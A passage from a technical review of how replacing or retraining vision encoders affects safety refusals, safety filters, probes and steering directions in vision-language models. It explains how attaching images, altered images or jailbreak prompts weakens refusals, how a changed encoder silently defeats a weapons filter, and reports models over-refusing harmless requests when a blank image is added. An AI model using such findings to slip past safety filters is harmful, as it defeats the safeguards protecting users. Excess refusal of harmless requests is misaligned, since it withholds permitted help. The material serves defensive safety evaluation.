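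Weakened refusals matter most for swaps 3 and 4. In swap 3, the language model may receive unfamiliar vectors from the new connector. In swap 4, the developer also retrains the language model, so it may refuse even text-only requests less reliably. Researchers have proposed two explanations for weakened refusals. One is that an image moves the model's internal state into a region where safety training had little effect. The other is that training on images and text damages the layers that produce refusals.

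### The same request with and without an image

At every layer, a language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token. The hidden state of the last token in the prompt largely determines whether the reply begins with a refusal. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) compares these hidden states, and the replies, for the same harmful requests with and without an image.

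The tests covered two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a similar model, ShareGPT4V. One test set, VLSafe, contains 1,110 malicious requests, each with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. The other pairs ordinary photographs with 330 jailbreak prompts, which people wrote to get around safety training. The table shows the percentage of replies that a separate language model judged unsafe.

| Model and test | Text only | Original image | Blank image | Image with noise added |
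|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, VLSafe | 1.9 | 61.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, VLSafe | 0.7 | 31.8 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 4.1 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, jailbreaks | 12.7 | 21.5 | 23.9 | 25.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, jailbreaks | 3.0 | 12.4 | 16.3 | 14.8 |
| ShareGPT4V, jailbreaks | 10.2 | 19.3 | 23.9 | 24.2 |

A blank image weakened refusals about as much as a real one, so the picture's content can't be the main cause. Each row also uses a single set of weights, so a general loss of refusals during training can't explain the differences between columns. But the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because adding an image also brings in the connector and whatever the language model learned about image vectors.

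When Liu, Shang and colleagues reduced the final layer's hidden states to two dimensions, inputs with and without images formed clearly separate groups. That is weak evidence on its own, since a model that can use images has to represent them somehow. Their intervention is more convincing. If h is the hidden state for a request with its image, they replaced it with

h + α(h_text − h_blank),

where h_text is the state for the request alone, h_blank is the state for the request with a meaningless image, and α sets the strength. With this correction, LLaVA-1.5 7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe fell from 61.5% to 3.2%. Its accuracy on science questions fell from 68.0% to 66.1%, and its score on a conversation test from 79.2 to 77.3. Neither test consists of borderline requests, so these small losses don't rule out a rise in excess refusals.

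### A shift towards "safe"

A more specific version of this explanation comes from Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. They averaged a model's hidden states over harmless text requests and over harmful ones. The difference between the two averages gives a vector s that points from "harmful" to "harmless". They then took requests with images, replaced each image with a caption, and measured how far the image had moved the hidden state compared with the caption. Call this shift m. The part of m that lies along s is

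(m · s / ‖s‖²) s.

For example, suppose s is (1, 0) and a harmful request has the hidden state (−2, 1) with a caption and (1, 4) with the image. The shift m is (3, 3), and its part along s, (3, 0), moves the request from the harmful side of zero to the harmless side. Subtracting (3, 0) from (1, 4) gives (−2, 4), which puts the request back on the harmful side but keeps the image's change to the second coordinate.

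In LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B, a linear classifier trained on hidden states from the middle layers separated harmful text requests from harmless ones with about 90% accuracy. When Zou and colleagues applied the same classifier to requests with images, it labelled about 70% of the harmful ones as safe. The shift in hidden states had a cosine similarity with s above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered, compared with below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images moved the hidden states in the same direction.

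On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests in several formats, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 49.2% of the text versions, 45.4% of those with a generated picture, and 69.3% of those with the harmful words written in the image. In this test, the increase came from moving the harmful words into the image, not from adding a picture. A single direction in a model's activations may also describe refusal poorly in some models. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports that refusals are much harder to separate linearly in Phi-3-Vision than in Qwen3-VL or LLaVA-1.6.

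Subtracting the part along s lowered the 69.3% to 39.7% and left scores on ordinary image tests almost unchanged. The method has to generate a caption for each request, which slows down every reply. Zou and colleagues found that the rate at which the models misjudged harmless requests as unsafe rose by at most 1.6 points, but these were ordinary requests that were unlikely to trigger false alarms.

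In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested three vision-language models on 20,531 images of things like guns, alcohol and pornography, and on captions of the same images. They asked each model to describe the toxic content and counted how often it avoided a toxic reply. For guns, Qwen-VL-Chat avoided one 86.9% of the time when given the caption but only 5.7% when given the image. The language model it was built from scored 86.4% on the captions, so image training had barely affected how it handled text. The test is a loose measure of safety, because refusing to describe a bottle of beer, for example, is usually just unhelpful.

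To reduce the gap, Xu and colleagues trained a model to give images and their captions similar hidden states. The model avoided toxic replies to 30.8% of the gun images, compared with 2.0% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. They started from a standard CLIP encoder, so a large change in refusals doesn't require a new kind of encoder. However, their system also retrieves a related text for each image, and that text may account for some of the improvement.

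### Newer models can refuse more with an image

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 with little or no safety training on images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten newer models on 472 harmful requests with different kinds of image. Five of them refused more than 90% of the time whatever the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate still fell, from 90.7% with text alone to 76.9% with a harmful image. Qwen3-VL-2B's rose from 85.6% with text alone to 95.6% with either a harmful image or a blank one.

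Refusals still depended mainly on the text. Li and colleagues found between 48 and 130 neurons in each model that drove refusals of harmful text, and suppressing them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points. When they repeated the search with harmful images, they found at most nine neurons, and suppressing those had no consistent effect. The ten models differ in their encoders, language models and training, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

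Images can also make a model refuse requests it should answer. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank image to 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12 of them without the image and 63 with it. Refusals rose from 12 to 46 for GPT-4o mini and from 11 to 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three open models showed no increase, while a fourth, Qwen3-VL-8B, refused about 30 percentage points more often.

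Qwen3-VL-8B refused more often when a blank image was added to the request, and a larger blank image raised the rate further, although neither carried any information about the request. It refused 54% of the requests without an image, 73% with a small blank image (64 tokens), and 86% with a large one (2,304 tokens). Adding a similar amount of filler text didn't raise the rate. If a new encoder produces more vectors per picture than the old one, that alone could change the refusal rate on the company's 500 borderline requests.

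### Damage from harmless training data

The other explanation concerns the language model's weights. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used LLaVA's training procedure to turn LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a language model with extensive safety training, into a vision-language model. They first automatically filtered unsafe text and images out of the training data, and they kept the CLIP encoder frozen.

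In text-only tests before and after the change, the language model's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak. The average over all prompts, most of which come from WildJailbreak, rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On three sets of harmful requests with images, the new system gave harmful answers 96.2% of the time. Its average score on seven ordinary text tests was 51.4% both before and after, so those tests did not detect the increase in harmful answers.

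A text request never reaches the encoder, so the increase on text must come from training the language model. This is the clearest separation of the encoder's effect from that of training in any of these studies, and it bears directly on swap 4. The 96.2% is harder to interpret, because there are no image results for the language model before training and Lee and colleagues never tried a second encoder.

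The study compared the hidden states of the original and retrained language models at each layer, using harmful questions, to find where the damage occurred. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusals, and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. Each layer receives the previous layer's output, so a low similarity at one layer doesn't prove that the layer itself changed much.

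Freezing groups of layers during training is a better test. In this experiment, training every layer led to harmful answers to 58.6% of the text requests (slightly more than in the main results). Freezing layers 6 to 14 reduced this to 41.3%, while freezing layers 0 to 5 gave 65.3% and freezing layers 15 to 31 gave 61.6%, so the middle layers seem to matter. But 41.3% is still about four times the original rate, and harmful answers to requests with images fell only from 97.3% to 91.5%. Damage to the middle layers is therefore at most part of the explanation.

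Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no loss on text in three other models. Differences between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues measured 58.7% harmful answers to text requests for LLaVA-1.5 7B, while Liu, Shang and colleagues measured 1.9% and 12.7% for the same model on their two test sets. WildJailbreak includes prompts designed to defeat refusals, and image training may weaken a model's resistance to those prompts before it weakens refusals of direct requests. A developer who makes swap 4 should test the new system with both direct text requests and text prompts designed to defeat refusals.

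### What repairs achieved and what they cost

Lee and colleagues also tried to restore the lost refusals with VLGuard, a set of safety examples with images. They either mixed these examples into the image training or trained on them afterwards. They also tried averaging the weights of two models, with 40% from the one trained on VLGuard afterwards and 60% from one with extra training on image conversations. In the table, excess refusals are refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. All figures are percentages.

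| Version of LLaMA-2 Chat 7B | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, images | Excess refusals, text | Accuracy on image tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before image training | 10.4 | – | 68.0 | – |
| After image training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| Safety examples afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| Averaged weights | 0.3 | 0.7 | not listed | 61.6 |

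Mixing in safety examples nearly eliminated harmful answers to image requests but hardly helped with text. Training on them afterwards fixed both, but the model then refused almost three-quarters of the harmless requests. Most of that model's drop in image accuracy came from MME, a test of yes-or-no questions, where its score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. Averaging the weights looks like the best compromise here, but it worked less well when Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure with Vicuna. The averaged Vicuna model still refused 31.1% of the harmless requests, and its image accuracy fell from 61.1% before the repair to 49.4%.

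After image training, a related model, Tulu-2, gave harmful answers to 64.7% of text requests and 95.4% of image requests. Further safety training on text alone lowered these rates to 40.9% and 90.8%. This fits the first explanation, since safety training on text seems to have little effect on how the model responds to images.

Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt takes fewer resources than any of these methods, but it can make the model refuse harmless requests. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL refused up to 43.7% of them with such an instruction.

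### Compressed models

Compression also changes weights that a developer has already evaluated, either by storing them in fewer bits or by pruning (setting some of them to zero). In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how both methods affect refusals in LLaVA-1.6 13B, using 420 harmful inputs. They counted a refusal as genuine only if the reply was coherent.

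| Version | Genuine refusals (%) | Incoherent replies (%) | Complied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 |
| 4-bit weights | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| 50% of weights pruned | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
| 50% pruned, connector only | 35.8 | 1.0 | 63.2 |

The original rate is low partly because 150 of the inputs pair a harmful image with a neutral question, which the model usually just answers. After half the weights were pruned, more than a fifth of the model's replies no longer made sense, so a tester who counted only harmful answers would wrongly conclude that pruning had made the model safer.

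Elluru and colleagues applied 4-bit compression to the encoder and connector of two other models, LLaVA-1.5 7B and BLIP-VQA, and accuracy on three ordinary question-answering tests fell by only 1.8 to 3.4 points. Pruning half the weights lowered it by 5.4 to 7.7 points. The refusal tests used a different model and a different 4-bit format, so these results don't establish that refusals fell while the same system's question-answering accuracy stayed nearly the same.

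Elluru and colleagues report no refusal results for compressing only the encoder, which would amount to a drop-in swap. They describe the heavy pruning in their refusal test as global, so it probably changed the language model too. Pruning only the connector reduced genuine refusals by just 3.2 points, but it is unknown whether pruning only the encoder would do more damage.

### An experiment that would isolate the encoder

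None of these studies replaced the encoder while holding the training procedure constant. For swap 3, the company could build on Zeng and She's control, which ran the old encoder through the new connecting parts, and compare three systems with the same frozen language model:

- the original system
- the old encoder with a newly trained connector
- the new encoder with a connector trained by the same procedure, on the same data

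Suppose the original model refuses 470 of the 500 borderline requests, the model with the original encoder and a retrained connector refuses 455, and the model with the new encoder and its own connector refuses 430. Retraining the connector accounts for 15 of the lost refusals, and changing the encoder accounts for the other 25. The company should train each new connector several times from different random starting weights, because a gap of 25 might be no larger than the usual variation between training runs. It should also count the individual requests on which the models differ, whether the change is from refusing to answering or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues collected both sets of answers for each comparison in a single session, because hosted models gave varying answers even at their least random setting.

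Each request should go to all three systems with its original image, with a blank image and with no image. Without an image, the systems should behave identically apart from random variation, so any larger difference would point to an unintended change in the setup. The blank image shows how much of the effect comes from merely attaching an image. Both encoders should supply the same number of vectors per image, or the experiment will mix up the effect of the encoder with the effect of image size that Zhang and colleagues found.

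For swap 4, the company would also train the language model, once with each encoder, from the same starting weights and on the same data. Replies to text-only requests would then show how much the training itself weakened refusals and whether the choice of encoder made that worse. Yang and colleagues already trained their 210 systems in much the same way. Running refusal tests on those systems would be an easy first step, provided their small language models refused enough harmful requests to begin with.

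## Filters, probes and steering directions built on the old features

Developers can supplement the language model's own refusals with safeguards that read or change the vectors inside the system. An image filter is a classifier that reads the encoder's features and blocks, for example, pictures of weapons. A probe is a small classifier that reads the language model's hidden states and might flag a request as harmful. A steering direction is a vector that the developer adds to hidden states to make some behaviour more or less likely, similar to the corrections that restored some of LLaVA's refusals.

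The developer fits each filter, probe and steering direction to the coordinate system of the old features. If replacing the encoder changes that coordinate system, the safeguard can stop working even though its own weights are the same.

### How a rotation breaks a filter

A linear filter with weights w and threshold t blocks an image with features z when

w · z > t.

Suppose w is (1, 0) and t is 0.5, so the filter blocks any image whose features have a first coordinate above 0.5. The old encoder gives a photograph of a weapon the features (1, 0) and a photograph of a cake the features (0, −1), so the filter blocks the weapon and lets the cake through.

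Suppose the company installs the new encoder from the earlier example, which rotates every vector by a quarter turn and doubles its length. The weapon's features become (0, 2) and the cake's become (2, 0), so the unchanged filter lets the weapon through and blocks the cake. The new encoder separates the two pictures just as well as the old one did, and the software reports no error, but the filter now uses what used to be the second coordinate. A steering direction would fail in the same way, because adding (1, 0) to the new vectors pushes them towards the cake.

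An image filter can have this problem after any swap because it takes the encoder's output directly as input. Probes and steering directions inside the language model are safer after swaps 1, 2 and 3, because the language model is unchanged and its hidden states keep the same coordinate system. But image requests may still produce hidden states unlike any the developer tested the probe on. After swap 4, training may have changed the coordinate system too.

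### Carrying a safeguard across

A developer who has fitted a map s(z′) = Az′ + b from new features to old ones can apply the old filter to the mapped features. The filter then blocks an image when

w · (Az′ + b) > t,

which is the same condition as

(Aᵀw) · z′ > t − w · b.

The first version maps the new features back to the old space, while the second maps the filter's weights forward and leaves the features unchanged. They make identical decisions, so the choice is only a matter of convenience. In swap 2 the system already computes s(z′), so the filter can use the stitching layer's output.

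In the example, the forward-mapped weights are (0, ½). The weapon scores 1 and the cake scores 0, so the filter works again with its original threshold of 0.5. The threshold has to change if the map has an offset. Suppose the new encoder also adds 3 to every second coordinate, which makes the weapon (0, 5) and the cake (2, 3). They now score 2.5 and 1.5, so the filter would block both at the original threshold. The map's offset is (−1.5, 0), so the correct threshold is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

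A steering direction needs a map from old to new, because the developer adds it to the new vectors, whereas a probe reads them. The map's offset is left out because a direction has no position. The rules for probes and steering directions can give different results. If the only change in the new space is that the first coordinate is doubled, a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (½, 1), while a steering direction of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) use these rules to move probes and steering directions between language models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*.

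### Classifiers moved between text models

The map in the example is exact, but a map between real models is only approximate. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, measured how much accuracy a classifier trained on one text model keeps when such a map is used to apply it to another. They used five embedding models, each of which turns a piece of text into a single vector. For each test, they trained a linear classifier on one model's vectors. They then fitted an affine map from a second model's vectors to the first's and ran the frozen classifier on the mapped vectors.

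With the map fitted on the test's own training texts, most classifiers lost little accuracy. A classifier built on Google's Gemini vectors sorted news stories by topic with 92.6% accuracy on those vectors and 91.6% on mapped vectors from OpenAI's model. Some losses were larger. On TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, a classifier built on Cohere's vectors fell from 97.0% to 91.2% on mapped Gemini vectors, nearly tripling its error rate. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy for the same pair of models fell from 65.0% to 56.8%.

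A classifier's confidence can change more than its accuracy. Gorbett and Jana also tested whether low confidence could distinguish unrelated texts from TREC questions. When a classifier built on OpenAI's vectors was run on Cohere's, its accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 94.4%, but its AUROC for detecting unrelated texts fell from 0.954 to 0.802. A safety filter applies its threshold to the confidence score, so a shift in scores can change which images it blocks.

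In another experiment, they fitted the map on unrelated text from Wikipedia and film reviews, then added 64 or 128 examples from the test's own domain. The table gives the percentage accuracy of classifiers built on Gemini's vectors and run on OpenAI's. The last column gives the accuracy of a new classifier trained only on 128 labelled examples.

| Test | Original classifier | Map from unrelated text | With 64 examples added | With 128 examples added | New classifier, 128 examples |
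|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 92.1 | 85.9 | 88.4 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia subjects) | 99.1 | 53.5 | 89.3 | 94.1 | 77.8 |
| TREC (question types) | 95.4 | 57.6 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 77.6 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.0 | 44.5 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 35.1 |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task. The map fitted on unrelated text transferred substantially, but the TREC classifier was still wrong more than 40% of the time. Even with 128 examples added, accuracy on TREC was 81.0% to 87.4% across the three model pairs in this experiment, compared with 95.4% to 96.6% for the original classifiers.

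These results suggest that a company moving a weapons filter should include pictures of weapons in the alignment set, which don't need labels. A map fitted only on holiday photographs would be closer to the case in the unrelated-text column.

These classifiers read each model's final output, whereas many probes read middle layers. When Gorbett and Jana generated answers from mapped hidden states, they got 0% accuracy from the middle layers and useful answers only from the last one or two. But they decoded the mapped states through the other model's output head, which is trained on final-layer states, so their result doesn't show that a probe trained on a middle layer would fail after mapping.

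### Probes and steering directions in related models

Chen and colleagues mapped middle layers between smaller and larger models from the same family. They trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight yes-or-no classification tasks and applied them to Pythia-160M through a fitted map. The transferred probes were about as accurate on average as probes trained directly on the larger model. When each probe used only a few selected features, transfer was weak on the datasets about programming code and language identity, but retraining the probe on the larger model restored its accuracy.

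They also moved steering directions between Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Each direction was meant to make the model answer English prompts in another language, and they tried 20 languages on 163 prompts. The table shows some results for directions moved from 9B to 2B.

| Language | Answers in that language, 2B model's own direction (%) | With the transferred direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 |
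| French | 83 | 77 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 |

For ten of the 20 languages, the transferred direction worked on fewer than 10% of prompts, while the 2B model's own directions worked on 19% to 72%. Transfer was better for languages more common in OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used to fit the map. Directions for following formatting instructions also transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because OpenWebText didn't contain the special markers that structure a chat. Both results suggest that safety directions may transfer poorly too, since harmful material is likely to be rare in an ordinary alignment set.

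None of those directions concerned safety. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested directions associated with harmful tool calls, in which a model asks other software to do something like rejecting job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. They built on a 2025 paper by Oozeer and colleagues that used learned maps to move safety interventions from smaller language models to larger ones. In each of three small models, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues found a direction associated with harmful calls, then mapped it into a larger model from the same family using a map fitted only on harmless inputs.

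Subtracting the mapped direction reduced the rate of harmful calls by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 35.15 points in Llama-3.1-70B. The third large model, Qwen3.5-27B, made no relevant calls during tuning, so there was nothing to reduce. Every intervention changed accuracy on ordinary tool use by less than 3 points. The reductions are direct evidence that a map fitted without harmful examples can carry some safety-related information.

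The size of the effect is uncertain because the reduction in Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 12.38 to 38.62 points depending on which language model judged the calls. In the opposite test, adding the mapped direction to that model raised harmful calls by 27.50 points, but a control direction computed from shuffled labels raised them by 46.50 points. The increase is therefore poor evidence that the mapped direction was specific to harm. Bonás and colleagues also had to tune the strength of each direction on the larger model's own responses to harmful requests, so even a successful transfer required harmful test cases for the new model.

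### Evidence from images

These experiments all used text models, so they don't establish that a filter can move between vision encoders. The most direct evidence comes from *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took ten networks trained to recognize the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet and fitted a linear map between every pair, using 1.3 million images without their labels. They then ran each network's final classifier on the mapped features of the others.

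The median loss in accuracy was 1.90% and the worst was 11.6%, relative to what the network supplying the features scored with its own classifier. Sometimes the old classifier improved. ResNet-v2-152's classifier scored 78.7% on its own features and about 82.5% on those of a stronger network, PNASNet-Large. When PNASNet-Large had random weights, no classifier scored above 5.5% on its mapped features, so the maps alone don't explain the accuracy.

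This is encouraging for image filters, but every network had learned the same 1,000 classes from the same photographs. A new encoder may never have learned a distinction that a safety filter needs, such as between a toy gun and a real one. If the new features lack that distinction, no map can restore it.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a working safeguard in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*. They built a detector for images altered to provoke harmful answers. They averaged the difference between a model's hidden states for altered and unaltered images, and flagged any input that lay far enough along the resulting direction. They then transferred the direction between LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 with a linear map fitted on harmless inputs.

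The table compares each model's own detector with the transferred one on three test sets, which differ in the harmful text used to make the altered images. The miss rate is the share of altered images that the detector fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of unaltered images that it flags. Both follow from the reported accuracy and recall, given equal numbers of altered and unaltered images. All figures are percentages.

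| Model and test set | Misses, own detector | Misses, transferred | False alarms, own detector | False alarms, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, HH-RLHF | 21.8 | 22.4 | 9.4 | 49.0 |
| LLaVA, D-corpus | 11.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA, Harm-Data | 57.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 21.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, HH-RLHF | 0.4 | 33.8 | 0.8 | 10.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, D-corpus | 36.8 | 19.4 | 1.0 | 19.8 |
| MiniGPT-4, Harm-Data | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 5.2 |

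After transfer, the detector missed a third of the altered images in the first MiniGPT-4 test set, up from almost none. In three other rows, it missed fewer altered images than before but raised many more false alarms, as a detector does when its threshold is too low. In one of those rows, it flagged 58% of the unaltered images.

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 differ in their language models as well as their encoders, so this was a bigger change than an encoder swap. The detector also looked for adversarial patterns rather than harmful content. The results still show that a detector using a map fitted on harmless inputs can work well on one kind of attack and badly on another.

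### Checking a mapped filter

The main figure to check is the false-negative rate, the share of harmful images that the filter lets through. The company should measure it on images that it didn't use to train the filter, fit the map or set the threshold. It should compare the rate for the old filter on the old encoder with the rate for the mapped filter on the new one. If the two encoders' vectors have the same number of dimensions, it can also run the unmapped filter on the new encoder to see how much the map helps.

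Suppose the company has 400 held-out photographs of weapons. The original filter misses 8 of them (2%), the unmapped filter misses 190 (47.5%), and the mapped filter misses 20 (5%). The map eliminates most of the added misses, but the filter still misses two and a half times as many weapons as the one the company approved, including at least 12 that the original caught. The company could lower the threshold until the filter misses only 8 again, but it would have to choose that threshold on separate images and then count the false alarms on harmless photographs. It should also report misses for each category of harm, because an average could hide a failure like the one on MiniGPT-4.

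Two alternatives are sometimes better than mapping. If the company still has the filter's labelled training images, it can train a new filter on the new features and run the same check. It could also keep the old encoder running just for the filter, so that the filter's decisions on any given image stay the same. This requires an extra encoder pass for every image, and the filter can miss details that only the new encoder captures. For example, a photographed page of instructions in small print might pass the filter because the old encoder can't resolve the text, while the new encoder can and passes the instructions on to the language model.

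## Inputs on which the old and new encoders stop agreeing

The average matching error on an alignment set barely reflects errors on image properties that are rare in the set, such as dense text in a collection of holiday photographs. A new system can therefore pass every check on ordinary pictures while its language model receives badly wrong features for a screenshot.

### Directions that hardly vary

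Let u be one number in the new encoder's features, and suppose that the old feature it should predict is exactly 3u. In the alignment set, u averages 0 and has a variance of 0.0001, so its typical size is √0.0001, or 0.01. The developer fits the map by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to keep the map stable. It chooses the coefficient b that minimizes

average of (3u − bu)² + λb²,

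and the solution is

b = 3v / (v + λ),

where v is the variance of u. With a penalty λ of 0.01, b is 3 × 0.0001 / 0.0101, or about 0.03, a hundredth of the true value.

The developer would hardly notice this mistake. When u is 0.01, the old feature is 0.03 and the map predicts 0.0003, so the typical error is about 0.03. If the old features have a total variance of 1, the mistake adds less than 0.001 to the held-out matching error. But for an image with u = 1, the old feature is 3 and the map predicts 0.03, so the error is 2.97. Testing on held-out images from the same source wouldn't reveal this, because u is tiny in those images too.

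Dropping the penalty would fix this example, but real features are noisier. Suppose the old feature also varies by about 0.1 in ways the map can't capture, and the alignment set has 1,000 images. The standard error of b is then 0.1 / (0.01 × √1000), or about 0.3, which means an error of about the same size at u = 1. If u doesn't vary in the alignment set, the data contain no information about b, and the pseudoinverse sets it to 0.

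Encoders are much easier to match along directions that vary a lot. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) fits linear maps between vision encoders and reports that their main directions of variation correspond almost one to one. However, the maps were fitted and tested on ImageNet, so the result doesn't show what happens along directions that hardly vary there. A map can extrapolate well. Gorbett and Jana fitted maps on unrelated text and kept much of a classifier's accuracy. But the developer can't tell from the alignment set alone whether a given map will do so.

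### A matched encoder on satellite images

FARE, the attack-resistant copy of CLIP trained on ImageNet, shows how much results can differ between datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues used each encoder on its own to classify pictures from 14 datasets. The table gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered pictures from eight of them.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | FARE-2 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
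| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of ImageNet classes) | 59.6 | 59.7 | 56.7 |
| Caltech (objects) | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| Cars | 77.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 70.6 | 58.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 95.2 | 89.5 | 77.7 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 |
| PCAM (microscope images of tissue) | 52.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

FARE-2's accuracy fell only 0.7 points on ImageNet but 37.2 points on EuroSAT, so at least 37% of the EuroSAT satellite images went from a right answer to a wrong one. FARE-4's EuroSAT accuracy was 18.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among the ten land-use types.

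A developer couldn't have predicted these losses from how unusual the pictures look. FARE-2 classified drawings as well as CLIP did, although they look very different from photographs, perhaps because they show the same kinds of objects as ImageNet. Its accuracy fell on ordinary photographs of cars and flowers when the task was to tell similar types apart.

Adversarial training is a confounder here. FARE trained the encoder to keep its features the same when a picture was slightly altered, which may have taught it to ignore faint patterns that distinguish one kind of farmland from another. FARE-4, trained on stronger alterations, also lost more than FARE-2. Schlarmann and colleagues didn't fine-tune a comparison encoder on the same pictures without alterations, so their results can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the narrow training set.

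TeCoA-2, which was trained with alterations of the same strength but not to preserve the original features, scored 26.1% on EuroSAT. Matching CLIP's features on ImageNet therefore gave FARE-2 no advantage on satellite images, although it helped on most of the other datasets.

### A later checkpoint of the same encoder

An experiment on bird photographs avoids the problem of adversarial training. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned a CLIP-style model on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. The model has an image encoder and a text encoder, and it identifies a bird by finding the species name whose text features are closest to the photo's image features.

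The researchers saved the model after 20 and 60 passes through the training data, then paired the image encoder from one saved version with the text encoder from the other. Replacing only the image encoder is like a drop-in swap, with the text encoder standing in for the connector and language model. The table gives the percentage of birds that each combination identified correctly. NABirds is another bird dataset, and the test used 348 of its classes that don't appear in CUB-200.

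| Image encoder | Text encoder | CUB-200 | NABirds, 348 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 passes | After 20 passes | 90.02 | 76.10 |
| After 60 passes | After 20 passes | 89.97 | 71.23 |
| After 20 passes | After 60 passes | 89.97 | 76.07 |
| After 60 passes | After 60 passes | 90.23 | 70.81 |

With the later image encoder, accuracy was almost unchanged on the dataset used for training but fell by 4.87 points on the other birds. Replacing only the text encoder hardly affected either figure. The two image encoders had the same architecture and came from the same training run, and both sets of images showed birds, so even a minor update can reduce accuracy on images closely related to the familiar ones while preserving it on the familiar ones.

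The table comes from a single run. When Onda and colleagues resampled the bird classes, the estimated loss ranged from about 3.8 to 6.1 points, but this range doesn't include variation between training runs. They also repeated the swap on three other models, and accuracy on the held-out birds changed by −2.4, +0.3 and −1.5 points with the later image encoder. The 2.4-point drop was clearly larger than the uncertainty from the choice of classes, while accuracy on that model's training dataset rose by 2.6 points. The other two tests had only 59 classes each, and Onda and colleagues regard the results of all three extra swaps as largely unresolved.

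Another test from the original run compared each picture with the average image features of each species, without using the text encoder. It was right about 88 to 91% of the time at every stage, although accuracy on the held-out birds fell by about 3 points between the two checkpoints. The later encoder could still separate most species, so some of the loss probably came from a worse fit between its features and the old text encoder. A developer might recover that part by retraining the connector, but this experiment had no connector.

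The size of the update may also be a useful warning sign. In a wider set of 78 comparisons covering four models, accuracy on held-out datasets tended to fall more when the weights changed more between an early checkpoint and the final one (correlation 0.73). Both encoders changed in those comparisons, and the correlation doesn't establish that the changes caused the loss of accuracy.

### Safety test images

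Developers tend to build alignment sets from captioned photographs or ImageNet because these are plentiful. These pictures mostly show objects and scenes that someone wanted to photograph or describe, and publishers often remove violent and sexual images before releasing a dataset. Safety testers look for images that these sets tend to lack, including screenshots of threatening messages, instructions written on paper, wounds, medical scans and weapons.

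Rare types of image cause the problem in the ridge example. Suppose u is 1 for a screenshot and 0 for a photograph. If a share p of the alignment set consists of screenshots, the variance of u is p(1 − p). With one screenshot in 10,000 images, the variance is about 0.0001, as before, and the map's error on every screenshot is 2.97. Raising the share to 1% reduces the error to about 1.5, and 10% reduces it to about 0.3 (assuming that the map includes an offset). A developer can therefore reduce the error considerably by adding unusual images to the alignment set, but a handful among 100,000 photographs will hardly affect the fit.

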